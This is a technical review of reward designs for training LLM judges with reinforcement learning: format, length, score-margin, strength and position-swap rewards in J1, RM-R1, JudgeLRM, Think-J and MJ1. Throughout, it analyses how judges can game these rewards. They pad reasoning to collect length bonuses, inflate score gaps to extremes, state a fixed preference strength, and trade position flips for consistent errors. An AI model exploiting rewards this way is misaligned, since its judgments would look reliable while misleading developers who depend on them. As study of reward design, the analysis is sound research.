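Whitehouse and colleagues tested a format reward for the tags around the reasoning in the 8-billion-parameter pairwise J1 judge. They report an overall score of 61.0 with the reward and 61.8 without it, although the five benchmark scores they list for the format run average 61.3. With the reward, the JudgeBench score fell from 42.0 to 40.3, or 6 pairs out of 350, and the FollowBenchEval score rose from 48.3 to 49.3, or 2 pairs out of 205. The RM-Bench score fell by 1.6 points, which is about one standard error if each item counts once. These results don't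 show that the format reward did harm, but there is no sign of a benefit either.

In RM-R1, adding a format reward after distillation did not significantly change task performance. Chen and colleagues explain that the distilled judges had already learned to follow instructions and format their output correctly. Nearly every rollout would then earn the format reward, so subtracting the group's mean reward would cancel it.

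In a third test, by contrast, judges were more easily biased when trained without a format reward. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained judges with GRPO from the same fine-tuned starting point, with and without a format reward. Bias sensitivity is the share of initially correct verdicts that become wrong after a change that should not matter, such as a more confident tone in the worse answer or a swap of positions. It rose from 10.8% to 13.6% without the format reward. RewardBench and JudgeBench scores also fell, while RMB and RM-Bench scores rose slightly.

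If the test used all 4,504 pairs in their benchmark and the judge was initially right on about three quarters of them, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points. The random choice of test pairs is then unlikely to explain the difference, though variation between training runs could. Zhou and colleagues attribute the change to the judge's tendency to skip its reasoning without the format reward. If so, the reward helped by preventing this, which matters little for judges such as J1's that write out their reasoning anyway. The reward still can't check what the reasoning contains. *Vero*'s version, for example, requires only that the reasoning tags aren't empty.

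RM-R1's run from an untrained start is harder to interpret. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the judge's outputs grew steadily longer, and the reward fell sharply near the end of training. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. Their comparison run, which started from a distilled judge, improved smoothly. But the untrained run differed in three ways: it used the additive reward, it had no distillation, and its prompt gave no guidance on how to structure the evaluation. The additive reward isn't an obvious cause of the fall, because a judge that guessed in the correct format would still collect about 1.5 of the 2 available points, which would limit how far the reward could drop.

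The same work includes an example of a tidy evaluation that overlooks inaccuracy. A judge trained without distillation compared two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease and preferred the one that looked more comprehensive and better organised, even though some of the listed symptoms are not typical of the disease. The distilled judge gave accuracy the largest weight and picked the other answer. This is a single case, and the lack of distillation may explain the mistake better than the reward does.

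### Holding the format with a KL penalty

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) train DeepSeek-GRM without a format reward and rely on a larger KL penalty to keep its output in the right format. They tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. That is 80 times RM-R1's coefficient and 8 times that of J1's 8-billion-parameter judge. When the coefficient was too small, the judge tended to collapse on parts of the benchmarks, such as the chat questions in RewardBench, and became biased towards some other domains.

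A KL penalty can preserve a format only if the reference model already writes it. DeepSeek-GRM was first fine-tuned on about 1.25 million examples, including 186,000 evaluations that had reached the right result. Without such fine-tuning, the same penalty would keep the model close to its original bad formatting. The penalty also applies to every change in the text, so it discourages useful changes in the reasoning as well as broken tags. The largest penalty coefficient tested was 0.08, so an even larger one might have worked better.

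### Paying for longer reasoning

Judges often write more as reinforcement learning proceeds, which makes it tempting to reward length directly. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, tested this on a 7-billion-parameter judge that scores both answers. On top of its other rewards, which include one for structure, the judge earned

R_length = 0.2 if the reasoning exceeds 120 tokens, −1 if the output reaches the token limit, and 0 otherwise

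On about 1,000 test pairs with human labels, F1 fell from 75.05 to 71.34. F1 combines precision (how often a verdict is right when the judge gives it) with recall (what share of the cases that deserve a verdict receive it). Precision rose slightly, from 74.90 to 75.81, but recall fell from 75.74 to 69.19.

However, the judge agreed with the human label on 78.28% of pairs in both versions, so its errors must have moved from one kind of pair to another. More of them may well be on ties, which make up only about a tenth of the test set but count as much as wins and losses if recall is an unweighted average over the three outcomes. If the judge missed roughly 25 more of the hundred or so ties and got as many more of the other pairs right, that would produce a fall of that size. A judge used only to pick a winner might therefore lose less than the F1 figures indicate.

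The model also learns little from the bonus. The threshold of 120 tokens is only a short paragraph, which the model can reach by padding, and once every rollout in a group exceeds it, the extra 0.2 cancels out. The bonus matters most when the other rewards are equal. In that case, a single short rollout in a group of seven gets an advantage of −2.45, even if its reasoning is just as good.

Judges seem to learn a suitable length when rewarded only for correctness. JudgeLRM's outputs grew during training without the length bonus, and the reasoning of most pairwise J1 judges settled at around 500 tokens with no length reward. J1's pointwise judge wrote 300 to 400 tokens, since it has no second answer to compare.

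When the RM-R1 group trained and tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with reasoning limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens, average accuracy improved as the limit rose. A higher limit lets the judge write more when a pair needs it, whereas a length bonus rewards more text on every pair. Xu and colleagues instead favor shorter outputs. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, they train the version of TIR-Judge built without distillation to imitate one of its own valid outputs per prompt, preferably the shortest or the one with the fewest tool calls. At 4 billion parameters, this version scored 1.2% higher than the distilled one.

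A penalty near the token limit has a clearer purpose, because an output that is cut off may never reach its verdict. JudgeLRM applies its −1 penalty only at the limit, so an output that stops one token earlier keeps the full bonus. *Vero* increases the penalty gradually from 0 to −1 over the last 2,048 tokens before the limit. An output that ends halfway through that range loses 0.5, so training can favour shorter outputs before any are cut off.

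## Rewarding scores and the margin between them

A judge that scores both answers can show how much better one is, which a judge that only names the winner can't. A correctness reward ignores the distance between the scores, so some developers have added rewards that depend on where the scores fall. These rewards use up to three properties of the scores:

- **Order:** the better answer has the higher score.
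- **Closeness:** both scores lie near reference scores, which come from a human rater or a stronger model.
- **Gap:** the two scores are far enough apart.

A judge can put two responses in the right order, separate their scores by a wide margin, or score them close to the references without doing all three. If the reference scores are 8 and 5, scores of 10 and 1 have the right order and a wide margin but are far from the references. If the reference scores are 6 and 5, scores of 5 and 6 are close to them but in the wrong order.

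The placement of scores matters most when a judge supplies rewards for training another model. *RRC* (2026) compares a conventional reward model with a generative one, both trained from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the same labelled pairs. The generative model was much better at ranking answers, but it brought only marginal gains when its output served as a numerical reward. *RRC* suggests that this is because training on comparisons doesn't prepare a model to produce a single meaningful number. The rewards in that experiment were the probabilities of the model's verdicts, so the result applies only indirectly to judges that write out scores.

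### Rewarding only the order

Whitehouse and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter pairwise J1 judge. The standard version names the better answer. The second gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, with at most one decimal place, and earns a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score and 0 otherwise. The third writes both scores and then a verdict, but only the verdict affects its reward, so giving the losing answer the higher score doesn't reduce the reward.

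| Benchmark | Verdict only | Scores only | Scores, then verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, human preference | 60.3 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| PPE, correctness | 59.2 | 59.7 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| RM-Bench | 73.4 | 72.3 | 71.5 |
| JudgeBench | 42.0 | 41.7 | 41.4 |
| FollowBenchEval | 48.3 | 46.3 | 41.0 |

The judge that writes only scores is about as accurate as the one that writes only a verdict. The largest difference in the table is the drop from 48.3 to 41.0 on FollowBenchEval, which is 15 of the 205 pairs and about 1.5 times the standard error calculated earlier. Whitehouse and colleagues describe the three versions as comparable, and point out that scores can also rank more than two answers and show how strong a preference is.

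It is less clear that these scores show strength. On the correctness part of PPE, the pairwise judge's scores clustered around a few values, with wider gaps between better and worse answers than the pointwise judge's. Whitehouse and colleagues attribute this to the pairwise judge's ability to contrast the two answers directly. Sampling may also contribute. A judge that might give either answer a 7 or an 8 will sometimes sample the scores in the wrong order, while a judge that chooses between 3 and 9 rarely will. The order reward would then encourage wide gaps even though it has no term for them, and a wide gap would not necessarily mean one answer is much better.

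### JudgeLRM's four terms

JudgeLRM's reward includes all three properties. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained judges of 3 and 7 billion parameters from Qwen2.5 chat models, using reinforcement learning alone and a single pass over a training set of 100,000 examples. Each judge reasons in text and then scores both answers from 1 to 10. The reward is the sum of four terms:

| Term | Value | Condition |
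|---|---|---|
| Structure | 1 | All tags are correct and in the right order |
| | −0.5 | A score is not a whole number from 1 to 10 |
| | −1 | The output has severe formatting errors |
| Relation | 2 | The scores have the same order as the reference scores |
| | −1.5 | Otherwise |
| Absolute | 1 | Both scores equal the reference scores |
| | 0.6 | The order is right, and the two scores' distances from their references add up to at most 2 |
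| | 0 | Otherwise |
| Confidence | 0.2 | The order is right, and the gap is at least as wide as the reference gap |
| | 0 | Otherwise |

Equal scores count as the right order only if the reference scores are also equal. Suppose the reference scores are 8 and 5 and the output has the correct tags:

| Scores | Structure | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
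| 7 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The order of the two scores affects the reward far more than their closeness to the reference scores. Reversing the order lowers the relation term alone by 3.5 points, while matching the references exactly adds only 1.2. Scores of 2 and 1 still receive 3.0, even though they are far from the references.

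The order also affects the reward more than the formatting does. An output with the right order but severe formatting errors earns at least 1 if the program can still read the scores, while a well-formatted output with the wrong order earns −0.5.

### What this reward encourages

If the four outputs above form one group under GRPO, their advantages are +0.86, +0.53, +0.31 and −1.70. Training makes the extreme scores, 10 and 1, slightly more likely because they are at least in the right order. If the group contains only the three correctly ordered outputs, the advantages are +1.30, −0.16 and −1.14, and training makes the same extreme scores much less likely.

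A correctness reward provides no signal once every rollout in a group puts the answers in the right order. JudgeLRM's reward still distinguishes between outputs in that case, but only by where they place the scores.

The confidence term sets a minimum gap but no maximum. Scores of 10 and 1, the widest possible gap, therefore earn the bonus whenever the order is right and the references aren't tied. Only the closeness term discourages such scores, and it stops doing so outside its narrow range. With references of 8 and 5, scores of 7 and 3 earn a reward of 3.2, the same as 10 and 1, although they are much closer to the references.

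How well a judge can predict the reference scores therefore determines whether extreme scores pay. Suppose a judge knows the right order but isn't sure of the references. If it writes 10 and 1, it is certain of the 0.2 bonus. If it writes moderate scores with a narrow gap, it may miss the bonus but has a probability *c* of landing close enough to earn 0.6. The moderate scores have the higher expected reward when

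0.6c > 0.2, which means c > 1/3

Moderate scores sometimes match the reference scores exactly or earn the gap bonus too, which lowers the threshold. A judge that has learned the usual range of the reference scores probably does better with moderate scores, but extreme scores are the better choice on pairs whose reference scores it can't predict.

Normalisation can make the 0.2 bonus decisive, even though the relation term can change the reward by 3.5 points. For example, seven rollouts might all have the right order but be too far from the references to earn anything for closeness. Three with wide gaps earn 3.2, and four with narrow gaps earn 3.0. Their advantages are +1.15 and −0.87, the same as for three correct verdicts and four wrong ones under a plain correctness reward.

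The confidence term also gives the judge no reason to express doubt. If the reference scores are 8 and 5, the judge receives −0.5 for scores of 1 and 10, and the same for 6 and 7, because both pairs reverse the order. A wide gap can add 0.2 to the reward if the order is right and doesn't lower it further if the order is wrong. The judge therefore has the same incentive to write a wide gap whether it is 55% or 95% sure of the order.

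### JudgeLRM's results

Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter judge on PandaLM, the human-labelled pairs from their length experiment. They removed the absolute and confidence terms together and kept the structure and relation terms. They also repeated the comparison without the tied pairs.

| Judge | Agreement with human labels | F1 | F1 without tied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.96 | 59.81 | 74.48 |
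| Structure and relation terms only | 75.78 | 70.36 | 82.44 |
| Full reward | 78.28 | 75.05 | 83.47 |

Rewarding the format and the order accounts for 11.8 of the 14.3 points gained in agreement. The two placement terms add the other 2.5 points, or about 25 pairs. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points if the two measurements are independent, so the evidence that these terms help is fairly weak. Even without them, the judge did better than one trained on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, which reached 73.57% agreement and an F1 of 67.98.

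The placement terms seem to matter mainly for ties. They raise F1 by 4.7 points on the full set but by only 1.0 when tied pairs are excluded and a predicted tie counts as choosing the first answer. The closeness term is probably more responsible for this improvement than the confidence term. When the reference scores are equal, any output with equal scores meets the confidence term's gap requirement, so that term only raises the reward for the right order from 2 to 2.2. The closeness term also encourages the judge to match the reference scores themselves. But the ablation removed both terms at once, so there is no direct evidence that the confidence term helps.

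The reference scores are another limitation because they came from GPT-4. A closeness reward trains a judge to reproduce GPT-4's scoring, including any systematic errors. It also requires a score for each answer, while most preference data only labels the better one. The trained judge still outperformed GPT-4 on PandaLM, where GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on only 66.47% of pairs. This is possible if many of GPT-4's errors are random and average out during training. However, the GPT-4 figure comes from earlier work, which may have used a worse prompt than the one that produced the training scores.

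JudgeLRM did poorly on broader benchmarks. Chen, Li and colleagues compared it with their own 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge, which also started from a Qwen2.5 chat model:

| Benchmark | JudgeLRM | RM-R1, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 75.2 | 85.2 |
| RM-Bench | 64.7 | 70.2 |
| RMB | 53.1 | 66.4 |

*Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 77.4% on RewardBench without training as a judge. JudgeLRM's training may not have improved its score on that benchmark, although the prompts differed. JudgeLRM's low scores don't show that its reward is worse than RM-R1's, because RM-R1 also had different training data and a distillation step.

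### Letting the reward grow with the gap

JudgeLRM's gap bonus has a fixed size. Huang and colleagues, citing JudgeLRM, also tried a reward that grows with the gap. They first trained open Qwen and Llama models to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on 707 carefully chosen pairs, then trained them with GRPO on HelpSteer2-Preference, a public collection of preference pairs. In this experiment, the judge gave each answer a quality score, such as 30 for one and 50 for the other.

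If *g* is the gap between the two scores, the margin term is +*g* when the judge scores the right answer higher and −*g* when it scores the wrong one higher. The published formula has these signs reversed, which would reward the judge for confident mistakes. This is probably a misprint, because the reported behaviour fits the version given here.

With the margin term, the scores went to extreme values such as 0 and 100, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge's accuracy on RewardBench was 82.0%, compared with 85.3% without the term. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 72.3% on the harder chat questions and from 80.4% to 76.1% on reasoning, but stayed at 96.1% on the easier chat questions. Huang and colleagues tried several other formulas for the margin but couldn't prevent the extreme scores. They also report a drop for a Llama judge, but all five of its figures are identical to those from a different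 experiment in the same work, so one set may be a copying error.

The extreme scores follow from the formula. If the judge has a probability *q* of preferring the right answer, its expected margin reward is

qg − (1 − q)g = (2q − 1)g

The expected reward increases with the gap *g* whenever *q* is above one half, so the widest available gap is best whether the judge's confidence is 51% or 99%. Doubling the reward or changing the scale doesn't help, because the expected reward is still linear in *g*.

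Huang and colleagues believe the solution requires preference data with absolute scores. JudgeLRM is trained on such data, but the closeness term in its reward restrains the judge only when the judge can get close to the reference scores. A different formula could in principle remove the incentive without any reference scores, if the penalty for a confident mistake grew faster than the reward for a confident correct judgment.

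The Bradley–Terry model, which many conventional reward models use, leads to one such formula. In this model, the probability that an answer with score *s₁* beats one with score *s₂* is σ(s₁ − s₂), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) criticises the usual judge rewards, including J1's, as heuristics with no explicit basis in a preference likelihood of this kind. A reward based directly on the likelihood would be log σ(g) for the right order and log σ(−g) for the wrong one. Its expected value is

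q log σ(g) + (1 − q) log σ(−g)

The derivative with respect to *g* is q − σ(g), so the maximum is where σ(g) = q. The best gap now depends on how sure the judge is:

| Reward | Best gap if 60% sure | Best gap if 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM's confidence bonus alone | 9 always qualifies | 9 always qualifies |
| Think-J's margin term, scores from 0 to 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bradley–Terry log-likelihood | 0.41 | 2.20 |

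A judge that writes a gap of 2.20 earns −0.11 if it is right and −2.30 if it is wrong. With a gap of 0.41, it earns −0.51 or −0.92. The wider gap therefore has the higher expected reward only when the judge is likely to be right. This holds for pairs that remain uncertain. If a judge memorises its training pairs and always gets them right, *q* approaches 1 and the best gap again grows without limit, although each further increase adds very little reward.

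### Grading the strength of a preference

A judge can also state the strength of its preference directly. Few judges trained with reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026 have a reward that grades the stated strength. The clearest example of one that does is Think-J, which names the better answer and adds a strength of 1 (slightly better), 2 (better) or 3 (much better). Huang and colleagues chose this short scale because finer scales tended to produce extreme scores. They consider strength labels easier to collect than absolute scores. For datasets without strength labels, they suggest training a Bradley–Terry reward model and using the difference between its scores.

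The reward combines three terms:

R = R_accuracy + βR_format + γR_strength

The accuracy term is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The format term is 0 for the correct format and −0.5 otherwise. The strength term is the distance between the stated strength and the labelled one. This term must be negative for accurate strengths to earn more, but the formula again lacks the minus sign.

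In the conference version of the work, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) varied the weight γ and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Weight of the strength term | 32-billion-parameter judge | 7-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.5 | 85.3 |
| 0.2 | 90.5 | 84.5 |
| 0.5 | 74.8 | 78.3 |

They suggest that the larger model can learn how strength relates to the verdict, whereas the extra task confuses the smaller one. But the gain of 1.0 point and the loss of 0.8 are each about one standard error, so chance could explain both. The fall at a weight of 0.5 is much too large for chance to explain, and it leaves the 32-billion-parameter judge well below the 86.5% it scored before training.

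The weights may explain the fall. With γ at 0.2 and a negative strength term, a correct verdict in the right format earns at least 0.6, even if its strength is off by 2, while a wrong verdict earns at most 0. With γ at 0.5, a correct verdict whose strength is off by 2 earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict with exactly the right strength. If the training code used the positive sign as printed, there would also be a tie, between a wrong verdict whose strength is off by 2 and a correct verdict with exactly the right strength. These ties occur only when the strength is off by 2, so they may not account for the entire fall.

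A judge can also limit how much reward it loses by always stating a strength of 2, which is never off by more than 1. The strength would then carry no information, but the judge would still have to find the better answer to earn the accuracy reward.

The format term had a larger effect in Think-J than in J1 or RM-R1. Without it, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 79.4% for the 32-billion-parameter judge and from 85.3% to 81.6% for the smaller one. Before reinforcement learning, Think-J's judges had only 707 examples to learn the template from, compared with about 8,700 in RM-R1, which may be why Think-J's judges still needed the format penalty.

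Other recent work uses preference strength or reference scores without rewarding a wide gap between scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) learns from the relative strength of preferences, with response time as one possible indicator, but it trains conventional reward models, not judges that reason in text. *FairJudge* (2026) trains a judge with GRPO and uses reference scores to set the reward. In a pairwise comparison, the judge earns 2 if its verdict (win, loss or tie) is consistent with the two reference scores, and 0 otherwise. When it gives a single score, its reward falls linearly with distance from the reference until it reaches zero.

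The linear reward avoids the abrupt cut-off in JudgeLRM's closeness term, because it increases with every step towards the reference until it reaches its maximum. It also doesn't reward an uncertain judge for exaggerating. If the judge assigns equal probability to references of 6, 7 and 10, its expected reward is highest when it gives the median, 7, as long as all three are close enough to 7 for the reward to stay above zero.

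## Rewarding the same correct verdict in both orders

None of the rewards described so far compares a judge's verdicts on the same pair in two orders, so a judge can earn a good reward while its verdict still depends on which answer comes first. Training often leaves this fault in place. *JudgePanel* (2026), which presents a judge trained with several rewards, reports that most of the specialised judges in its comparison have position bias. Whitehouse and colleagues address the problem in J1 with a swap reward. The judge evaluates each preference pair in both orders and earns

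R = 1 if it names the better answer both times, and 0 otherwise

### Correct in both orders, or merely consistent

An agreement-only reward is 1 if the same answer wins in both orders, even if the other answer is labeled as better.

| Verdict with the better answer first | Verdict with the better answer second | Swap reward | Agreement-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
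| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |

The swap reward and the agreement-only reward differ only when the judge is wrong in both orders. A judge that always prefers the longer answer earns the full agreement-only reward on every pair, but it earns the swap reward only where the longer answer is better. The agreement-only reward has the practical advantage of working on unlabelled pairs.

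Evaluators use both ideas as measures. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) gives a formula for position-consistent accuracy, which is the average of the swap reward over a test set, so the swap reward trains a judge directly on that measure. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, checks only whether a judge's preference stays with the same answer after a swap and whether ties stay ties. Its eight untrained judges failed this check in 31.4% of cases on average, and the best failed in 24.4%.

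### What the swap reward pays for

Let *p* be the probability that the judge is right on a pair when the better answer comes first, and *q* the probability when it comes second. The judge samples the two verdicts separately, so its expected swap reward is pq. If *m* is the average of *p* and *q*, and *d* is half the difference between them, then

pq = (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d²

At a fixed average accuracy, the reward is highest when *d* is zero, meaning that the judge is equally accurate in both orders. A judge with *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1 earns 0.09 on average, while one with *p* = *q* = 0.5 earns 0.25. Both would earn 0.5 on average under the correctness reward.

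The chance of a correct verdict in both orders is the product of the chances in each order for a single pair, but not for averages over a benchmark. If a judge always gets half the pairs right and is right 20% of the time in each order on the other half, its accuracy is 60% in each order. Multiplying 60% by 60% gives 36%, but the judge is right in both orders on 52% of pairs.

The expected value of the agreement-only reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Its derivative with respect to *p* is 2q − 1, which is negative when *q* is below one half. On a pair that the judge gets right only 30% of the time in either order, training would therefore push it towards being wrong every time. The swap reward never does this, because its derivatives with respect to *p* and *q* are *q* and *p*, which cannot be negative.

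Those derivatives also show that the swap reward gives more weight to improvement in the order where the judge is less accurate. At p = 0.9 and q = 0.1, a small improvement with the better answer first counts for a tenth as much as it would under the correctness reward, while the same improvement with the better answer second counts for nine tenths as much. But the judge can learn from a correct verdict only if it sometimes produces one, and here it rarely does when the better answer comes second.

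A judge that cannot tell the answers apart and names the first with probability *f* has p = f and q = 1 − f, so its expected swap reward is f(1 − f). Training acts on the log-odds of a verdict, ln(f/(1 − f)), and the slope of the reward with respect to the log-odds is f(1 − f)(1 − 2f). When the slope is negative, training reduces the preference for the first position. The last column below gives the share of groups that provide any signal if the judge produces five rollouts in each order and each rollout is paired with one from the other order.

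| Chance of naming the first answer | Expected correctness reward | Expected swap reward | Slope of swap reward | Groups with a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 76% |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.21 | −0.084 | 69% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.09 | −0.072 | 38% |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.01 | −0.010 | 5% |

Unlike the correctness reward, the swap reward favors reducing this judge's bias, but the training signal is strongest at a moderate bias and almost vanishes at 99%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the rare successes, but the 95% of groups with no successes still provide no signal. The swap reward is therefore least effective on the most biased judges, and a developer might first have to weaken an extreme bias in some other way.

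If a judge has some ability to pick the better answer, reducing its position bias raises even its correctness reward. Suppose it would be right 73% of the time in each order without bias. If a preference for the first position shifts its log-odds by 2 toward that position, it is right 95% of the time when the better answer comes first but only 27% when it comes second. Its average accuracy falls to 61%, and its expected swap reward falls much further, from 0.53 to 0.26.

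### Putting both orders in one batch

The swap reward for a rollout depends on how the judge evaluates the same pair in the other order, so Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of every pair in the same training batch. They sample five rollouts for each order, or ten per pair. If their batch size of 512 counts prompts, a batch contains 256 pairs and 2,560 rollouts.

They don't specify how a rollout in one order finds its partner in the other, and the choice matters. Suppose that four of five rollouts are right when the better answer comes first, but only one of five when it comes second. Three ways of matching them give quite different results for the group with the better answer first:

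- **One partner each.** The single correct rollout from the other order will probably have a correct partner. That partner earns 1 and gets an advantage of +2.0. The other four rollouts earn 0 and get −0.5, although three of them were right.
- **Average over all partners.** Each correct rollout earns 0.2, because one in five of its possible partners is right, and the wrong one earns 0. After normalisation, the advantages are +0.5 and −2.0, exactly as under the correctness reward.
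- **All partners must be right.** Every rollout earns 0, and the group provides no signal.

Averaging nearly cancels the effect of the swap reward under standard GRPO, although it looks like the fairest method because no rollout's reward depends on which partner it happens to get. Every correct rollout in a group gets the same discount, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it. The discount matters only when no rollout in the other order is correct, because the whole group then earns 0. J1's results differ clearly between the correctness and swap rewards, so its code probably doesn't combine averaging with separate normalisation for each order.

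It is also unclear whether the swap reward replaced the correctness reward or was added to it. J1 defines the swap reward as 0 if the judge errs in either order, which suggests a replacement, but J1 also describes "adding" the reward. If the two rewards were summed, a correct rollout would earn 1 when its partner was wrong and 2 when its partner was correct. The judge would then still get a training signal from the correctness reward even if it were never right in both orders.

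### J1's comparison

Whitehouse and colleagues trained three versions of the 8-billion-parameter pairwise judge. One saw each pair in a single random order and another saw both orders, both with the correctness reward. The third saw both orders with the swap reward. The first set of results comes from the correctness part of PPE, with about 12,700 pairs:

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
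|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.7 | 54.1 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Single-order data | 58.3 | 57.6 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Both-order data | 59.2 | 58.4 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Swap reward | 58.4 | 58.2 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

Showing the judge both orders made almost no difference to the flip rate here, while the swap reward lowered it by 8.1 points and raised position-consistent accuracy by 4.8 points. With this many pairs, the choice of test pairs can't explain changes of that size, though each version was trained only once. J1's prompt also tells the judge not to let the order influence its decision, but the judge trained on both orders still changed its verdict on more than a third of the pairs.

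Single-order accuracy fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4% in one order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other, which is about as much as chance would produce. If the judge flips less often but is no more accurate, some of the former flips must have become errors in both orders. Their number can be calculated from the accuracy figures, because the share of pairs that a judge gets right in exactly one order is the sum of its two single-order accuracies minus twice its position-consistent accuracy.

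| Outcome | Both-order data | Swap reward | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 39.1 | 43.9 | +4.8 |
| Right in exactly one order | 39.4 | 28.8 | −10.6 |
| Wrong in both orders | 21.5 | 27.3 | +5.8 |

By this calculation, 55% of the net reduction became consistent errors. The published flip rates give a lower estimate of 41%. Flips fell by 8.1 points, of which 4.8 became correct in both orders and the remaining 3.3 became consistent errors. The estimates differ because the judge trained on both orders was right in exactly one order on 39.4% of pairs but flipped on only 36.8%. Outputs with no readable verdict could explain the gap, if they count as wrong but not as flips.

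Either way, the result is close to that of tossing a coin for every pair on which the judge contradicts itself, which would turn half of the contradictions into correct verdicts and half into consistent errors. The swap reward seems to have made this judge less sensitive to order without making it better at telling good answers from bad ones.

The reward allows this outcome because a flip and a consistent error both earn 0, so the judge loses nothing by replacing one with the other. On a pair it can't decide, the judge earns almost nothing if it strongly prefers the first position, and 0.25 on average if it picks at random in each order. If it chooses by a feature that doesn't depend on order, such as length, it earns 1 whenever that feature points to the better answer, which averages 0.5 if the feature is unrelated to quality.

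Fewer flips don't always help the person using the judge. Suppose a developer runs both orders and discards any pair on which the judge is inconsistent. Based on the figures in the last table, the developer would keep about 71% of pairs with the judge trained with the swap reward, compared with 61% with the other judge. But only 62% of the first judge's consistent verdicts are right, compared with 65% of the other's. Using the published flip rates instead, the figure is about 62% for both judges. Flips help the developer identify pairs on which the judge is unreliable, and the swap reward eliminates some flips without correcting the underlying errors.

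### A smaller effect on JudgeBench

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, and the results there look different:

| Judge | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, swapped | Right in both orders | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.4 | 42.3 | 32.3 | 37.4 |
| Single-order data | 48.3 | 59.4 | 36.6 | 32.9 |
| Both-order data | 63.1 | 51.4 | 42.0 | 27.7 |
| Swap reward | 52.3 | 64.6 | 45.4 | 26.0 |

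Most of the improvement here came from the both-order data. The swap reward added 3.4 points of position-consistent accuracy (12 pairs) and lowered the flip rate by 1.7 points (6 pairs), but both changes could be due to chance. Consistent errors rose by only about 1 point, so there is no sign of the trade-off seen on PPE, though the sample is too small to rule it out.

The accuracy columns suggest that the swap reward didn't remove the judge's preference for a position on JudgeBench. A judge that ignored order would score about the same in both orders. A large gap arises when the judge prefers one position and the better answer comes first more often in one order than in the other. The judge trained with the swap reward did 12.3 points worse in the original order than in the swapped one. It was right only in the original order on 24 pairs and only in the swapped order on 67. The judge trained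 on both orders did 11.7 points better in the original order, so the two judges seem to have preferred opposite positions. The judge trained on single-order data leaned the same way as the one trained with the swap reward, so the direction may well vary from run to run. PPE can't confirm this, because every judge, including the untrained one, was about equally accurate there in both orders.

J1's main 8-billion-parameter judge also seems to have been trained without the swap reward, since its headline scores of 59.2% on PPE correctness and 42.0% on JudgeBench are the same as those of the version trained on both orders with the correctness reward. Whitehouse and colleagues selected models by their accuracy on RewardBench, measured in one random order. This selection would not have favored a judge that was more consistent but no more accurate. They report no comparison of this kind for the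 32- and 70-billion-parameter judges.

### MJ1, which repeats only the last stages

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026), in *MJ1*, adapted the idea to a judge that compares answers containing images as well as text. The judge starts from an open Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for each token. It writes its evaluation in five stages:

1. It describes the images in the prompt and in both answers.
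2. It lists the claims that each answer makes.
3. It checks those claims against its descriptions.
4. It evaluates both answers against criteria for the task.
5. It gives each answer a score from 1 to 10, with no ties allowed.

To test for position bias, the training program swaps the two answers in the prompt and every reference to them in the first three stages. It deletes the last two stages, and the judge writes them again at temperature 0, always choosing the most probable next token. The program then checks whether the preference "correctly inverts", meaning that a judge that scored response A higher before the swap now scores response B higher.

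The total reward is the sum of three terms. Format is worth up to 0.2, a correct order of the scores is worth 1, and consistency is worth 1. If the program can't read the scores, the total is 0. The phrase "correctly inverts" leaves open whether consistency requires the right verdict or only the same one:

| Original verdict | Verdict after the swap | Total if both must be right | Total if agreement is enough |
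|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Kumar and colleagues present their term as an extension of J1's, which suggests that it rewards consistent verdicts only when they are correct. If it also rewarded consistent wrong verdicts, a judge that was wrong in both orders would receive as much reward as one that was right in the first order and changed its verdict in the second.

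Keeping the first three stages also means that the reward penalises position bias only in the evaluation and the scores, not in the notes they are based on. Suppose the judge describes whichever image comes first more carefully and so finds more to praise in it. The swap moves that description along with its answer, so the judge will probably prefer the same answer again and earn the consistency reward. In a new run with the answers in the other order, the judge would describe the other image more carefully and might reverse its verdict.

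### One group for both orders

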